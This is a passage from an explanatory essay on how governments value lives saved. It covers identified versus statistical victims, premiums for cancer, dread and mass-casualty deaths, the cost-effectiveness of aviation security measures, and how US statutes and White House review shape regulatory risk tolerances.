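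Many of these donations were hypothetical. Some researchers still find the effect. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims, but people in a good mood did not. Genevsky, Vastfjall and colleagues, in *Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, found that people gave more to orphans shown in photographs than to orphans shown in silhouette. It is hard to tell whether the effect depends on mood and presentation or some of these results are due to chance.

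The failures bear mostly on the effects of pictures and stories, and less directly on Small and Loewenstein's finding about victims who have already been chosen. That finding, though, comes from modest samples, and the Habitat result barely reached statistical significance. None of the experiments asked people to choose between saving someone and leaving them to die, which is the choice rescuers face.

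### Rescues, dialysis and rare diseases

The standard anecdote is the rescue of Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours in a Texas well in 1987. Her family received over $700,000 in donations. Jenni and Loewenstein claim that such sums could have saved hundreds of children through preventive care, and Small and Loewenstein repeat the claim. Saving even 200 children would require a cost of at most $3,500 per life, but the median medical measure in the Harvard collection cost $19,000 for a single life-year. The donations are also poor evidence of what people will pay for a rescue because, according to Jenni and Loewenstein, the money arrived in the months after it. Better evidence is that nobody at the time questioned spending whatever the rescue took.

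An identified victim can also prompt donations that help unidentified people, even when the victim is already dead. After newspapers printed the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old who drowned on the way to Europe, a charity that rescues migrants at sea reported a 15-fold rise in donations within a day, according to *Know Your Nuggets*.

In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the impulse to save an identifiable person from avoidable death with little regard to cost. Kidney failure is the usual example in American public spending. Dialysis machines were once so scarce that a committee in Seattle chose which patients would get treatment. In 1971 a patient underwent dialysis in front of a committee of Congress, and the next year Congress extended Medicare to nearly everyone with permanent kidney failure, whatever their age. The patients were identifiable,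 they were sure to die without treatment, and nearly all of them could benefit from it, so it is impossible to tell from this case which of these facts moved Congress.

Rare diseases raise the same difficulty. £1 million buys about three QALYs at the top of NICE's range for ultra-rare disease drugs, compared with nearly 29 at its normal upper limit. Doctors may know every patient who would take such a drug, but its maker also has to recover its research costs from few customers, and would ask for a high price even if the patients were anonymous. In 2008 NICE declined to adopt a rule of rescue as a separate principle, because it also had to consider anonymous patients with nobody to argue for them.

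The comparison between medicine and regulation shows the opposite pattern. Doctors treat people they can identify, while regulators almost always protect people they can't, yet the median control on toxic substances in the Harvard collection cost about 150 times as much per life-year saved as the median medical measure. Other influences on public spending can therefore easily outweigh any effect of identification.

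### One miner now or two later

Suppose a rockfall traps a miner, and a $10 million rescue is certain to save him. The same money would buy roof supports that prevent two expected deaths among the region's 10,000 other miners over the next ten years. The mining authority can afford only one.

Many people feel a duty to rescue the trapped man. Jenni and Loewenstein cite the philosophers Allan Gibbard, who holds that it is immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved, and Douglas MacLean, who thinks rescues often "defy economic or even risk-minimizing sense". But the authority also has a duty to give the other miners a safe place to work, so an appeal to duty doesn't settle the choice.

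A more precise argument compares what each person stands to lose, one person at a time. The trapped man will lose his life, while each of the others bears an extra 1 in 5,000 risk of death without the supports. His claim is therefore 5,000 times as large as anyone else's, and fairness seems to favour him. But he would still win if the supports prevented 200 deaths, because each of the others would then bear only a 1 in 50 risk, and he would win even if they prevented 5,000. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to add up the smaller claims at some point, and then needs a reason not to add them up when the supports would prevent only two deaths.

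The trapped man's own willingness to pay doesn't help much either. People will pay more than ten times as much to remove a 10% chance of death as a 1% chance, and he would presumably give everything he has. But money is of little use to a man about to die, so his offer reflects how little the money means to him and doesn't show that his life matters more than another miner's.

The main argument against priority is that every statistical death is some person's death. Two of the other miners will die just as surely as the trapped man, and each will have a family. If a survey found that the roof was about to fall on two particular men, each would have a claim as strong as his, and there would be two of them. Yet the roof was just as dangerous before the survey. If priority depends on knowing who will die, an official who prefers the rescue has a reason not to commission the survey. Jenni and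 Loewenstein also worry that advocates of a policy will emphasize the victims they can identify and point out that nobody knows whom the alternative would save.

A defender can answer that the survey reveals a risk already concentrated on two men, while some future deaths really are a matter of chance, so nobody yet has a large claim. Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that this difference matters much. They compare a vaccine that will kill ten people with a hidden sensitivity to it with one that will kill ten people at random. Nobody can warn the victims in either case.

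*Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, discusses these disputes. Daniels thinks that how concentrated a risk is may matter morally, though knowing a person's name does not, and that reasonable people will disagree about how much concentration matters. Another contributor, Marcel Verweij, doubts that the claims of individuals can justify a rule of rescue and looks for a justification in solidarity within a group.

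The solidarity argument resembles Schelling's own view, as the economist Robert Frank describes it in a passage quoted by Econlib. A community may spend millions to rescue a trapped miner but refuse to spend $200,000 on a guardrail that would save a life a year. Schelling did not call this irrational, because running a small risk on the road is different from abandoning a known victim.

Before the rockfall, when the victim could have been any of the miners, a promise of rescue would have cut each miner's risk of death by about 1 in 10,000, and the supports would have cut it by 2 in 10,000. At a VSL of $10 million, the difference is worth $1,000 to each miner, or $100 a year over the ten years. The solidarity shown by a rescue would have to be worth at least that much to justify choosing it over the supports. Someone who goes underground every day might well pay $100 a year to know that others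 would come for him. The wider public might pay too, but if its payments count, a miner whose accident is televised has a better claim to rescue than one whose accident is not.

Viscusi drew a different lesson in 1992. He suggested that if people put a higher value on saving identified victims, governments may need to rethink the value they use for statistical victims, who eventually become identified. In the example, the supports cost $5 million per death prevented and the rescue costs $10 million. An authority that is willing to pay for the rescue and can raise more money has no good reason to refuse the supports.

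## Whether dreaded and mass-casualty deaths should count for more

The miners in that example would all have died in the same way, but regulators usually have to compare different kinds of death. A limit on arsenic prevents slow deaths from cancer, while a crash barrier prevents sudden ones on the road. Many people feel that some deaths are worse than others and that governments should pay more to prevent them. They may especially want to avoid a long illness, a danger they dread because they can't control it, or an accident that kills many people at once. The evidence for paying a premium is quite different for each of these, even though a nuclear accident could involve all three.

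### The cancer premium

In its 2001 framework, HSE valued preventing a cancer death at twice its road benchmark, or about £2 million. It believed that cancer was the only cause of death for which people would pay extra, and it planned research to check this. EPA's *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2010) proposed a smaller increase of 50% to the VSL for cancer, as a placeholder while the agency pursued longer-term research. In its *Review of Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2011), the EPA Science Advisory Board said that the public may well value cancer risks differently from injury risks. But EPA (2016) reported that its guidance had stayed essentially the same since 2000. Regulators still normally apply the ordinary VSL to cancer deaths, as *Estimated values of avoiding cancer risks by cancer site and population* explains.

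Surveys find a premium, though often a smaller one than these agencies proposed. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2014), in *Assessing Whether There Is a Cancer Premium*, surveyed a large, nationally representative sample of Americans, who valued preventing a cancer case that would begin ten years later at $10.85 million, 21% more than the median VSL for sudden deaths. The premium was larger for policies that would reduce the risk to zero. This resembles Jenni and Loewenstein's finding that people prefer to save 25 people out of 25, and it suggests that people pay partly for the satisfaction of ending a problem.

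In *Effects of Disease Type and Latency on the Value of Mortality Risk*, Hammitt and Liu surveyed about 1,200 people in Taiwan. Respondents would pay about a third more to avoid cancer than to avoid a similar chronic disease, but 1.5% less for each year before the disease appeared. Over 20 years, that delay reduces the value by about 26%, which almost exactly offsets the premium for cancer.

Agencies often discount faster than that. At 3% a year, a death 20 years away counts as 0.55 of a death today. With EPA's proposed 50% premium it would count as 0.83, and with HSE's doubling as 1.11. The discount rate can therefore determine whether a cancer death counts for more or less than a death in a car crash.

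The premium could reflect either the illness before death or dread of the disease itself. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (2016) combines the two in a single "context effect". It separates this from the effect of delay using people's trade-offs between cancer risks and the risk of dying instantly on the road. If people pay mainly to avoid the illness, the case for paying more applies equally to other slow, painful deaths, such as those from lung disease, and analysts could count the illness directly.

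A patient who spends two years at a health weight of 0.5 before dying loses one QALY, which HHS values at about $726,000, or 5% of its VSL. Cancer premiums in surveys are several times as large, so either the health weights understate how bad the illness is or people would also pay to avoid something else. An agency that counts the illness and then adds a full cancer premium would count much of the suffering twice.

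None of these premiums can explain why cancer rules have cost so much more than safety rules. Even without discounting, OSHA's arsenic rule cost about 28 times as much per life saved as collapsible steering columns, and HSE's premium would account for only a factor of two.

### Dread and lack of control

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, concluded that safety on the London Underground deserved a substantial premium over road safety. The premium came entirely from people's concerns about control, voluntariness and responsibility. A driver who feels unsafe can slow down, for example, but a passenger on an underground train has to rely on the operator to be careful. The possibility that one accident might kill many passengers added nothing to the premium.

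Similar reasoning led to a higher proposed value for terrorism deaths. In *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, a study for the Department of Homeland Security, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) started from an average VSL of about $6.5 million, much of it based on risks at work. They suggested that the right value for terrorism deaths might be twice as high, because people may find terrorism more frightening, more uncertain and harder to control than those risks.

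When researchers asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to compare the deaths directly, people valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural disaster death, but about as highly as preventing a traffic death. On this evidence, an agency that already uses a VSL suited to road accidents has little reason to raise it for terrorism.

Some of the extra value people place on avoiding dreaded risks may also come from misjudging how large the risks are. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Sacrificing Civil Liberties* that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were the kind of event that leads to such errors, because so many people died in one place and the publicity was extraordinary. Lack of control is a better reason for a premium, since a passenger can know the exact risk and still resent having no say in it. But if a government used a VSL of $10 million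 for roads and added a 50% premium for trains, it would spend $15 million to save a train passenger and refuse to spend $11 million to save a driver.

Fear is also a harm in itself, and it affects many people who will never be in an accident. If a million commuters would each pay $20 a year to stop worrying about tunnel fires, relieving that worry is worth $20 million a year. But adding a premium to the value of each death prevented is a poor way to count this benefit. It would credit hidden sprinklers with relieving fear even if commuters didn't know about them, and it would miss the reassurance provided by a uniformed guard who prevented no deaths.

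### One accident that kills 1,000, or 1,000 that kill one

The usual way to give large accidents extra weight is to raise the number of deaths, N, to a power:

weight of an accident = N^γ

If γ (gamma) is 1, every death counts equally, however many people die together. If γ is above 1, deaths in large accidents count for more. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) calls this preference catastrophe aversion and the opposite preference catastrophe acceptance.

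A thousand accidents that kill one person each have a total weight of 1,000, whatever the value of γ, because 1 raised to any power is 1. One accident that kills 1,000 people has a weight of 1,000^γ. The last column shows what a government would pay to prevent each death in the large accident if it pays $10 million to prevent a death in an accident that kills one person.

| γ | Weight of one accident that kills 1,000 | Compared with 1,000 separate deaths | Value per death |
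|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 331 | A third as bad | $3.3 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | Equally bad | $10 million |
| 1.2 | 3,981 | 4 times as bad | $40 million |
| 1.5 | 31,623 | 32 times as bad | $316 million |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times as bad | $10 billion |

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis implicitly sets γ at 1, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by the VSL. The American limit on expected casualties from a rocket launch does the same. Several European countries instead use a chart that shows how often accidents may kill N or more people. A limit line with a slope of 1 allows accidents with ten times as many deaths to happen a tenth as often, while a slope of 2 allows them only a hundredth as often. Any slope steeper than 1 implies catastrophe aversion.

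Giving extra weight to large accidents leads to more deaths. With γ at 1.2, a government would accept 3,900 deaths in separate accidents to prevent a single accident that kills 1,000, so 2,900 more people would die. The weighting also depends heavily on what counts as a single event. If a heatwave kills 1,000 people across a country in a week, an analyst could treat it as one disaster or as 1,000 separate deaths. At a γ of 1.2, the deaths get about four times as much weight if they are treated as one disaster.

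### Whether people want large accidents to count for more

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than a few severe ones. Most surveys have found the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results on choices involving human lives. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

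In Jones-Lee and Loomes's survey, 67% of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate Underground accidents would be worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident would be worse. In a 2010 study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated γ at 0.84. Some respondents explained that they would hold the authorities responsible for repeated small accidents but regarded a rare large one as bad luck.

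Some of the results on this list are weak evidence about catastrophes. In one experiment, Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. Ten people would die on average either way, and all but one respondent chose equal doses.

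Rheinberger and Treich classify this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 to 3, which nobody would notice. The respondents almost certainly wanted to be fair, and they gave nearly the same answers when asked which option was fairer.

The wording of a question also affects people's choices. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save exactly 200 of them. The other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain result. When it described them as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. In a later version that mentioned both, 43% chose the certain result.

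The studies that found catastrophe aversion include one of 22 senior French officials and one about nuclear power. Most questions in all these surveys concerned fewer than 1,000 people, so they provide little evidence about disasters that could ruin a country. People also struggle to feel the difference between 10,000 deaths and 20,000, which may explain why they give each additional death less weight but doesn't justify it. For ordinary accidents, the surveys give governments no good reason to set γ above 1 and only a doubtful reason to set it below 1.

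In a case from Schelling's 1968 essay, most people would risk the larger accident. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they fly separately, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that all will die; otherwise none will. The expected number of deaths is one either way, and Schelling thought the family should fly together. Yet the President and Vice President of the United States fly separately, because the country needs one of them to survive. The two cases differ in how the deaths affect other people.

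### Counting the wider damage directly

The best reasons for giving large accidents extra weight also concern other people. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals, close down an industry or destroy trust in officials who had said it could not happen. Some of the damage may be permanent. A town of 1,000 people can recover from ten deaths, but if everyone dies there is nobody left to rebuild it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Few people would disagree, but a disaster on that scale is too different from a train crash to tell us much about how to weigh one.

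The usual reply is that these are separate harms, which analysts should count directly. Suppose an accident kills 1,000 people and also causes $5 billion in disruption. At a VSL of $10 million, the total loss is $15 billion, or 1.5 times the value of the deaths. A γ of 1.06 gives the same total. But if a ship sinks with 1,000 passengers and causes almost no disruption, the same γ exaggerates the loss. If a reactor accident forces a city to evacuate and kills nobody, the formula gives it a weight of zero for any positive γ. Counting the disruption separately handles all three cases. It also includes the benefits of measures such as evacuation plans, which may limit disruption even when they prevent few deaths.

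Some of these harms, such as a loss of public trust, are very hard to price. Analysts may leave them out, and officials may then treat them as zero, as they may with the deaths EPA no longer values. That is a fair reason to include them, but a power of N doesn't measure public trust. It would be better to state a rough sum that others can dispute, or to calculate how large the loss would have to be to change the decision.

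Mueller and Stewart take this approach to terrorism in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. They reject the doubled value and use the ordinary one, then add the economic, social and psychological costs of an attack case by case.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After the attacks of September 11, the US government required airlines to install hardened cockpit doors. It also puts armed air marshals on some flights. *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (Stewart and Mueller, 2008) estimated the cost per life saved for both measures.

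They assumed that, without extra security, terrorists would repeat the attacks once every ten years and kill about 3,000 people each time, or 300 a year on average. Better intelligence and screening would stop half of these attacks before anyone boarded. Stewart and Mueller divided the other half equally among cockpit doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals, so each would stop 16.67% of attacks. But they expected marshals to be on only one in ten of the flights that terrorists chose, which reduces the marshals' share to 1.67%. Then:

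cost per life saved = yearly cost ÷ (share of attacks stopped × 300)

| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of attacks stopped | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved a year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Range under other assumptions | $400,000 to $2 million | $90 million to $450 million |

The equal division is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even if marshals stopped every hijacking on the flights they boarded and nothing else worked, they would cost $30 million per life saved.

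At the $6.5 million VSL that Robinson and colleagues started from, deaths from terrorism would have to count about 28 times as much as other deaths to justify the marshals. The doubled value of $13 million would still be about 14 times too low. If the whole premium came from the size of the attack, γ would have to be about 1.41, so that 3,000 deaths in one attack counted as much as 83,000 separate ones. No survey described here supports a premium near that size.

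Stewart and Mueller add that the money would save far more lives if the government spent it on something like smoke alarms, which they say save a life for $200,000. But their source, Tengs and Graham, gave that figure as the cost of saving a year of life. At 10 to 20 discounted years per life, the cost per life saved would be $2 million to $4 million. The mistake weakens the comparison, but the alarms would still cost less than a fortieth as much per life saved as the marshals.

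### The economic damage and the break-even method

A cost per life saved leaves out everything else that an attack destroys. In 2008 Stewart and Mueller argued that this hardly mattered because two adjustments would cancel out. They cited an estimate that the economic losses from terrorism are about as large as the value of the lives lost, and another that raising taxes to pay for security doubles its true cost. But *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) put the total cost of the September 11 attacks at up to $200 billion, which is about ten times the value of 3,000 lives at $6.5 million each.

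The 2013 paper therefore counts all the losses in a break-even analysis, like the earlier one for air cargo screening. It includes only attacks that would have succeeded without the measure:

break-even attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of attacks stopped)

With the 2008 figures, air marshals break even at about 2.8 attacks a year if only deaths are counted. If each attack causes $200 billion in losses, marshals break even at one attack every 3.7 years and cockpit doors at one every 830 years. Counting economic damage thus strengthens the case for marshals far more than doubling the value of each death would. But if attacks came once every ten years, marshals would still return only 37 cents for each dollar spent.

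Stewart and Mueller's own results in 2013 were less favourable to marshals. By then marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and would break even only if there were more than two attacks a year. A programme that trains and arms pilots would break even at one attack every 50 years. Secondary barriers, which block the way to the cockpit when a pilot opens the door during a flight, would break even at one every 200 years. According to the Mershon Center, Stewart and Mueller credited marshals in a later book with reducing the risk of attack by only 0.2%.

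### Deterrence and attackers who adapt

Air marshals could prevent attacks on flights they never board, because terrorists don't know which flights they are on. By the time of the 2008 analysis, marshals had made 59 arrests since 2001, none related to terrorism. Police Magazine's *Fly the Deadly Skies* (2015) objects that arrests are a faulty measure of the programme's value. The objection is sound, because a perfect deterrent and a useless programme would both lead to no terrorism arrests, so the arrest record can't show whether the programme works.

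If there were one attack every ten years and each caused $200 billion in losses, air marshals would have to prevent 4.5% of attacks to justify their 2008 cost. An official could reasonably believe that they do. If only the deaths counted, they would have to prevent 46%, which is much harder to believe because they ride on so few flights.

Attackers can also change their plans. A terrorist who can't get into a cockpit may bomb an airliner or a train instead, so some of the 50 lives a year that hardened doors appear to save may be lost in other attacks. Stewart and Mueller answer that many terrorists plan badly, learn slowly, and often choose targets almost at random. That makes elaborate adaptation less likely, but choosing an easier target takes little skill.

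The number of attacks is the least certain figure. Hijackers had killed nobody in the United States in the years before 2001, and the September 11 attacks killed about as many people as all international terrorism had from 1988 to 2000. As of 2008, no hijacking had succeeded anywhere since those attacks. Extra security may have prevented more attacks, or there may have been few to prevent. In an interview quoted in Bet On It's *Viscusi on Risk Analysis of Terrorism*, Viscusi described estimates of the danger as "all over the map". If terrorists would repeat the September 11 attacks once a century instead of once a decade, the cost per life saved rises to $8 million for the doors and $1.8 billion for the marshals.

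Officials can still choose between security measures without knowing how often attacks would happen or how much more a terrorism death should count. Valuing each death more highly would raise the benefits of marshals, armed pilots and barriers by the same proportion. It could justify spending more to stop hijackings, but it would not justify funding marshals before the cheaper measures. Stewart and Mueller propose cutting the marshals' budget by 75%, doubling the budget for armed pilots and fitting barriers to every American airliner. This would save about $860 million a year, and they expect any loss of security to be negligible.

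## Why tolerances differ: statutes, politics and central review

No single official could carry out that plan, because Congress sets the air marshals' budget while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules on cockpit barriers. Many American bodies share authority over risk. Congress has passed separate laws for food, air, workplaces and chemicals, often years apart, with different tests for how much risk an agency may leave in place. Public alarm and lobbying also affect which hazards get a law or a rule. Since the 1970s, presidents have had a White House office review agencies' rules to make the results more consistent, with limited success.

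### Four legal tests

The strictest test, set by the Delaney Clause of 1958, bars the FDA from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk and however useful the additive.

National air quality standards depend on health alone. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set them at a level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this wording bars EPA from considering cost. The ruling upheld a decades-old interpretation, according to Resources' *Clean Air*. States may still consider cost when they decide which polluters must cut emissions. The Act's wording is hard to apply to pollutants with no known safe level, because it gives no clear stopping point above zero. EPA admitted in a review of 15 of its early impact analyses that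 tests based on health thresholds or technical feasibility often fail to distinguish between options.

For toxic substances at work, OSHA must protect workers' health as far as is feasible, even for someone exposed throughout a working life. In the Benzene case (1980), the Supreme Court threw out a tenfold cut in the benzene limit because OSHA had not shown that the old limit left a significant risk. The lead opinion suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death could be significant and a 1 in a billion chance could not. OSHA's benchmark for carcinogens comes from the 1 in 1,000 figure. In the Cotton Dust case (1981), the Court rejected textile companies' argument that OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. It reasoned that Congress had already put workers' health ahead of everything except feasibility.

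Feasibility depends partly on what an industry can afford. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis Neutral?*, the law professor David Driesen cites an appeals court that upheld an OSHA rule costing about $240 million, because the industry's producers earned more than $857 million a year. Workers in a profitable industry can therefore get more protection than workers who face the same danger in a struggling one.

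The fourth test balances costs against benefits. Courts read the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 this way when EPA tried to ban asbestos. EPA issued the ban in 1989, after studying asbestos for more than a decade. According to *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, the agency could estimate the costs and the cancers avoided for only 31 of the 39 products it considered, and it counted only 13 years of exposure. The Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court refused to give much weight to benefits that EPA had not quantified, and it objected to how the agency had counted and discounted the rest.

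EPA never again used the original act to ban a chemical already on the market (Rothschild 2024). Some agency staff and environmental groups blamed the act's cost-benefit requirement. But the act also required EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, and the court found that the agency had not properly examined alternatives to a ban. Congress removed both requirements in 2016. EPA now decides without considering cost whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable, and in 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos the country still imported.

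### One carcinogen under four laws

Suppose 10,000 people take in 100 units of an imaginary carcinogen, and each unit adds a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of fatal cancer. With no rule, 100 of them will die. Everyone agrees on these facts and on the cost of each step:

- Cutting exposure from 100 units to 40 costs $120 million and prevents 60 deaths.
- Cutting it from 40 to 20 costs another $1 billion and prevents 20 deaths.
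- Cutting it from 20 to 1 costs another $3.8 billion and prevents 19 deaths.
- Banning the chemical costs another $1 billion and prevents the last death.

The industry can afford $2 billion in total. The balancing test uses a VSL of $10 million, with no discounting. The law gives no number for the health test, so the table is based on the assumption that officials stop tightening the standard at a risk of 1 in 10,000. This is EPA's ceiling for hazardous air pollutants, and the part of the Clean Air Act on those pollutants would normally cover a carcinogen.

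| Test | Limit | Lifetime risk that remains | Deaths that remain | Cost per death prevented in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 0 | None | 0 | $1 billion |
| Health alone | 1 unit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $200 million |
| Feasibility | 20 units | 2 in 1,000 | 20 | $50 million |
| Balancing | 40 units | 4 in 1,000 | 40 | $2 million |

The cost of the last step varies 500-fold, although all the officials used the same science and followed the law. Congress caused the whole difference, though a critic who found these four rules in a table like Morrall's might blame the agencies.

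The tests' order of strictness can also change. If the industry could afford only $100 million, the balancing test would still require the cut to 40 units, but the feasibility test would not require even that. If people initially took in only 5 units, their risk would be half OSHA's benchmark, and OSHA might be unable to act, even though that risk is five times EPA's ceiling for air pollutants. If nobody could estimate the risk per unit, a balancing test might produce no rule, while the Delaney Clause would require only a finding that the chemical causes cancer.

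Agencies' actual decisions differ less than the table suggests. Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* reports that, other things being equal, EPA was less likely to choose a standard if it cost more and more likely to choose it if it saved more lives. But the law limited how far EPA could openly weigh costs and benefits. EPA's review of 15 impact analyses found that the agency could legally take full account of the results in only six.

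### Cost as the default

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court reduced one source of variation, which is whether agencies consider cost. Congress had instructed EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary", and EPA made that finding without considering cost. The Court held that the phrase required at least some attention to cost, and added, "No regulation is 'appropriate' if it does significantly more harm than good." It did not require EPA to put a dollar value on every effect.

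Graham and Noe (2026) argue in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* that courts now expect agencies to weigh costs against benefits unless a statute forbids it. They cite a case in which the Fifth Circuit struck down a rule requiring tracking devices on fishing boats because its benefits were insignificant compared with its costs. They expect the trend to speed up after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Both worked at OIRA under President George W. Bush, Graham as its head, and they welcome the change. The trend should bring the risk tolerances of rules under vaguely worded laws closer together, but it can't affect the Delaney Clause or the air quality standards, where Congress was clear.

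### Accidents, alarm and lobbying

Laws often follow disasters. In September 2008 a commuter train hit a freight train in Los Angeles, in a collision that killed 25 people. About a month later, Congress ordered the automatic train controls whose costs turned out to be far above their benefits. Accident investigators had recommended such controls for years, so the crash mainly affected when Congress acted. But it also meant that Congress voted with known victims in mind, and because the law required the controls, no agency could reject them on cost.

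The best-known evidence about public alarm comes from EPA's own report *Unfinished Business* (1987), for which about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems. They concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's own estimates of risk. EPA put great effort into hazardous waste sites, which worried the public, although the staff generally rated them a low or medium risk. It did much less about radon and other indoor air pollution, which the staff rated among the highest risks to health.

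This doesn't prove that EPA's priorities were wrong. The rankings were the staff's judgements of the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because EPA had already worked hard on it. The staff also didn't compare the cost of reducing each risk. And EPA had to follow its statutes, in which Congress had given it large programmes for waste but little authority over the air inside people's homes.

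Organised interests can push for weaker or stronger regulation. The cost of a rule often falls on a few companies that have good reason to lobby, while its benefits are spread over millions of people who may never hear of it. That would lead to too little regulation. But a rule can also create business for other companies. Driesen notes that ethanol producers used political pressure to win favourable treatment in an EPA rule on cleaner petrol, even though the parties had negotiated a rule that favoured no fuel. He also cites a study of EPA's decisions on 19 pesticides. The agency's estimates of costs and benefits influenced the decisions, but so did whether growers or environmentalists took part and who was running EPA.

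### Breyer and the last 10%

Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge and later a Supreme Court justice, also blamed habits inside the agencies. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he described "tunnel vision", in which officials pursue a single goal until they do more harm than good. His main example was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, from a case he had heard. The site was a swamp, so no children ate its soil, and it was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts on 70 days a year. The government wanted one company to spend $9.3 million to raise that to 245 days.

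Breyer thought that public alarm, the detailed laws Congress writes in response, and cautious methods of estimating risk reinforce one another. When officials choose high estimates to be safe, the public sees frightening numbers and demands more action.

Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, reject the claim that agencies systematically regulate too much. They find little support for it in political science and argue that theories predicting too little regulation are at least as plausible. An environmental agency and an energy department may lean in opposite directions. Tunnel vision also explains inconsistency only in part. It can explain why one agency pays $50 million to prevent one more death, but not why another fails to prevent a death that it could prevent for $1 million. The explanation for that failure must be weak laws, small budgets or effective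 opposition from industry.

### OIRA as the remedy

If separate agencies can't see how their spending compares, an office that sees all their rules might do better. President Nixon set up an early form of central review in 1971, the Quality of Life Review, which formally covered all health, safety and environmental rules but in practice covered only EPA's, according to Dudley (2019).

The modern system of central review dates from February 1981, when President Reagan issued Executive Order 12291. It required agencies to show that a major rule's benefits outweighed its costs, as far as the law allowed, and to send their rules to OMB before publishing them. OIRA, which Congress had created a few months earlier to control government paperwork, took on the reviews. Reagan's supporters argued that review would coordinate agencies' priorities and restrain officials who regulate too much. Bagley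 and Revesz call these functions harmonising and checking, and in their view OMB did a lot of checking and not much harmonising.

President Clinton kept the system in 1993 under Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. His order requires benefits to "justify" costs rather than outweigh them, so agencies can weigh fairness and effects they can't measure. It also limits how long OIRA can hold a rule and requires more disclosure. Agencies must do a full analysis of rules that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year.

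OIRA has power because an agency generally can't publish a significant rule until OIRA finishes its review, and OIRA can return the rule for more work. Between 1981 and 1987, OMB returned an average of 38 rules a year and agencies withdrew another 52. Driesen adds that agency staff have reported not considering requirements they expected OMB to reject, so the formal record understates OMB's influence. Yet OIRA has had only 40 to 60 staff since 1990.

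Circular A-4 of 2003 gives agencies common instructions for their analyses, including that they report results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Agency Independence* (2014), the law professor Michael Livermore argues that such standard methods also constrain reviewers at OIRA, because an agency that has followed them can defend its rule against an official who merely dislikes it.

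### From 2023 to ten for one

OMB proposed a new version of Circular A-4 in April 2023 and received 4,492 comments. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) cites a count that found only 185 of them unique and substantive. OMB (2023) issued the final text that November. It set a default discount rate of 2%, recommended counting effects worldwide, and allowed analysts to give more weight to costs and benefits for poorer people (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

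The lower discount rate alone could have narrowed the gap between cancer rules and safety rules. A $10 million rule that prevents one death 30 years from now costs about $18 million per life saved at 2%, less than a quarter of the figure at 7%.

In January 2025 President Trump restored the 2003 text through Executive Order 14192, which also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one and to keep the total cost of new rules, minus savings from repeals, below zero. A cap on costs could in theory encourage agencies to drop their worst rules first, but this one doesn't count the benefits lost through repeal. For every $100 million saved, repealing a rule that costs $100 million per life saved would lead to one more death, while repealing one that costs $108,000 per life saved, as the truck brake rule does, would lead to more than 900. An agency gets the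 same credit under the order for both, although Clinton's order still requires it to analyse the lost benefits.

In February 2025 another order extended OIRA's review to independent agencies, which earlier presidents had mostly exempted. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) applies Clinton's rules to them. The agencies covered include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the latter cited the change when it dropped its double value for children. The change is the largest expansion since 1993 in the range of hazards that a single office can compare. Graham and Noe note that reviewing independent agencies has long had support from both parties.

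### Whether review made costs more equal

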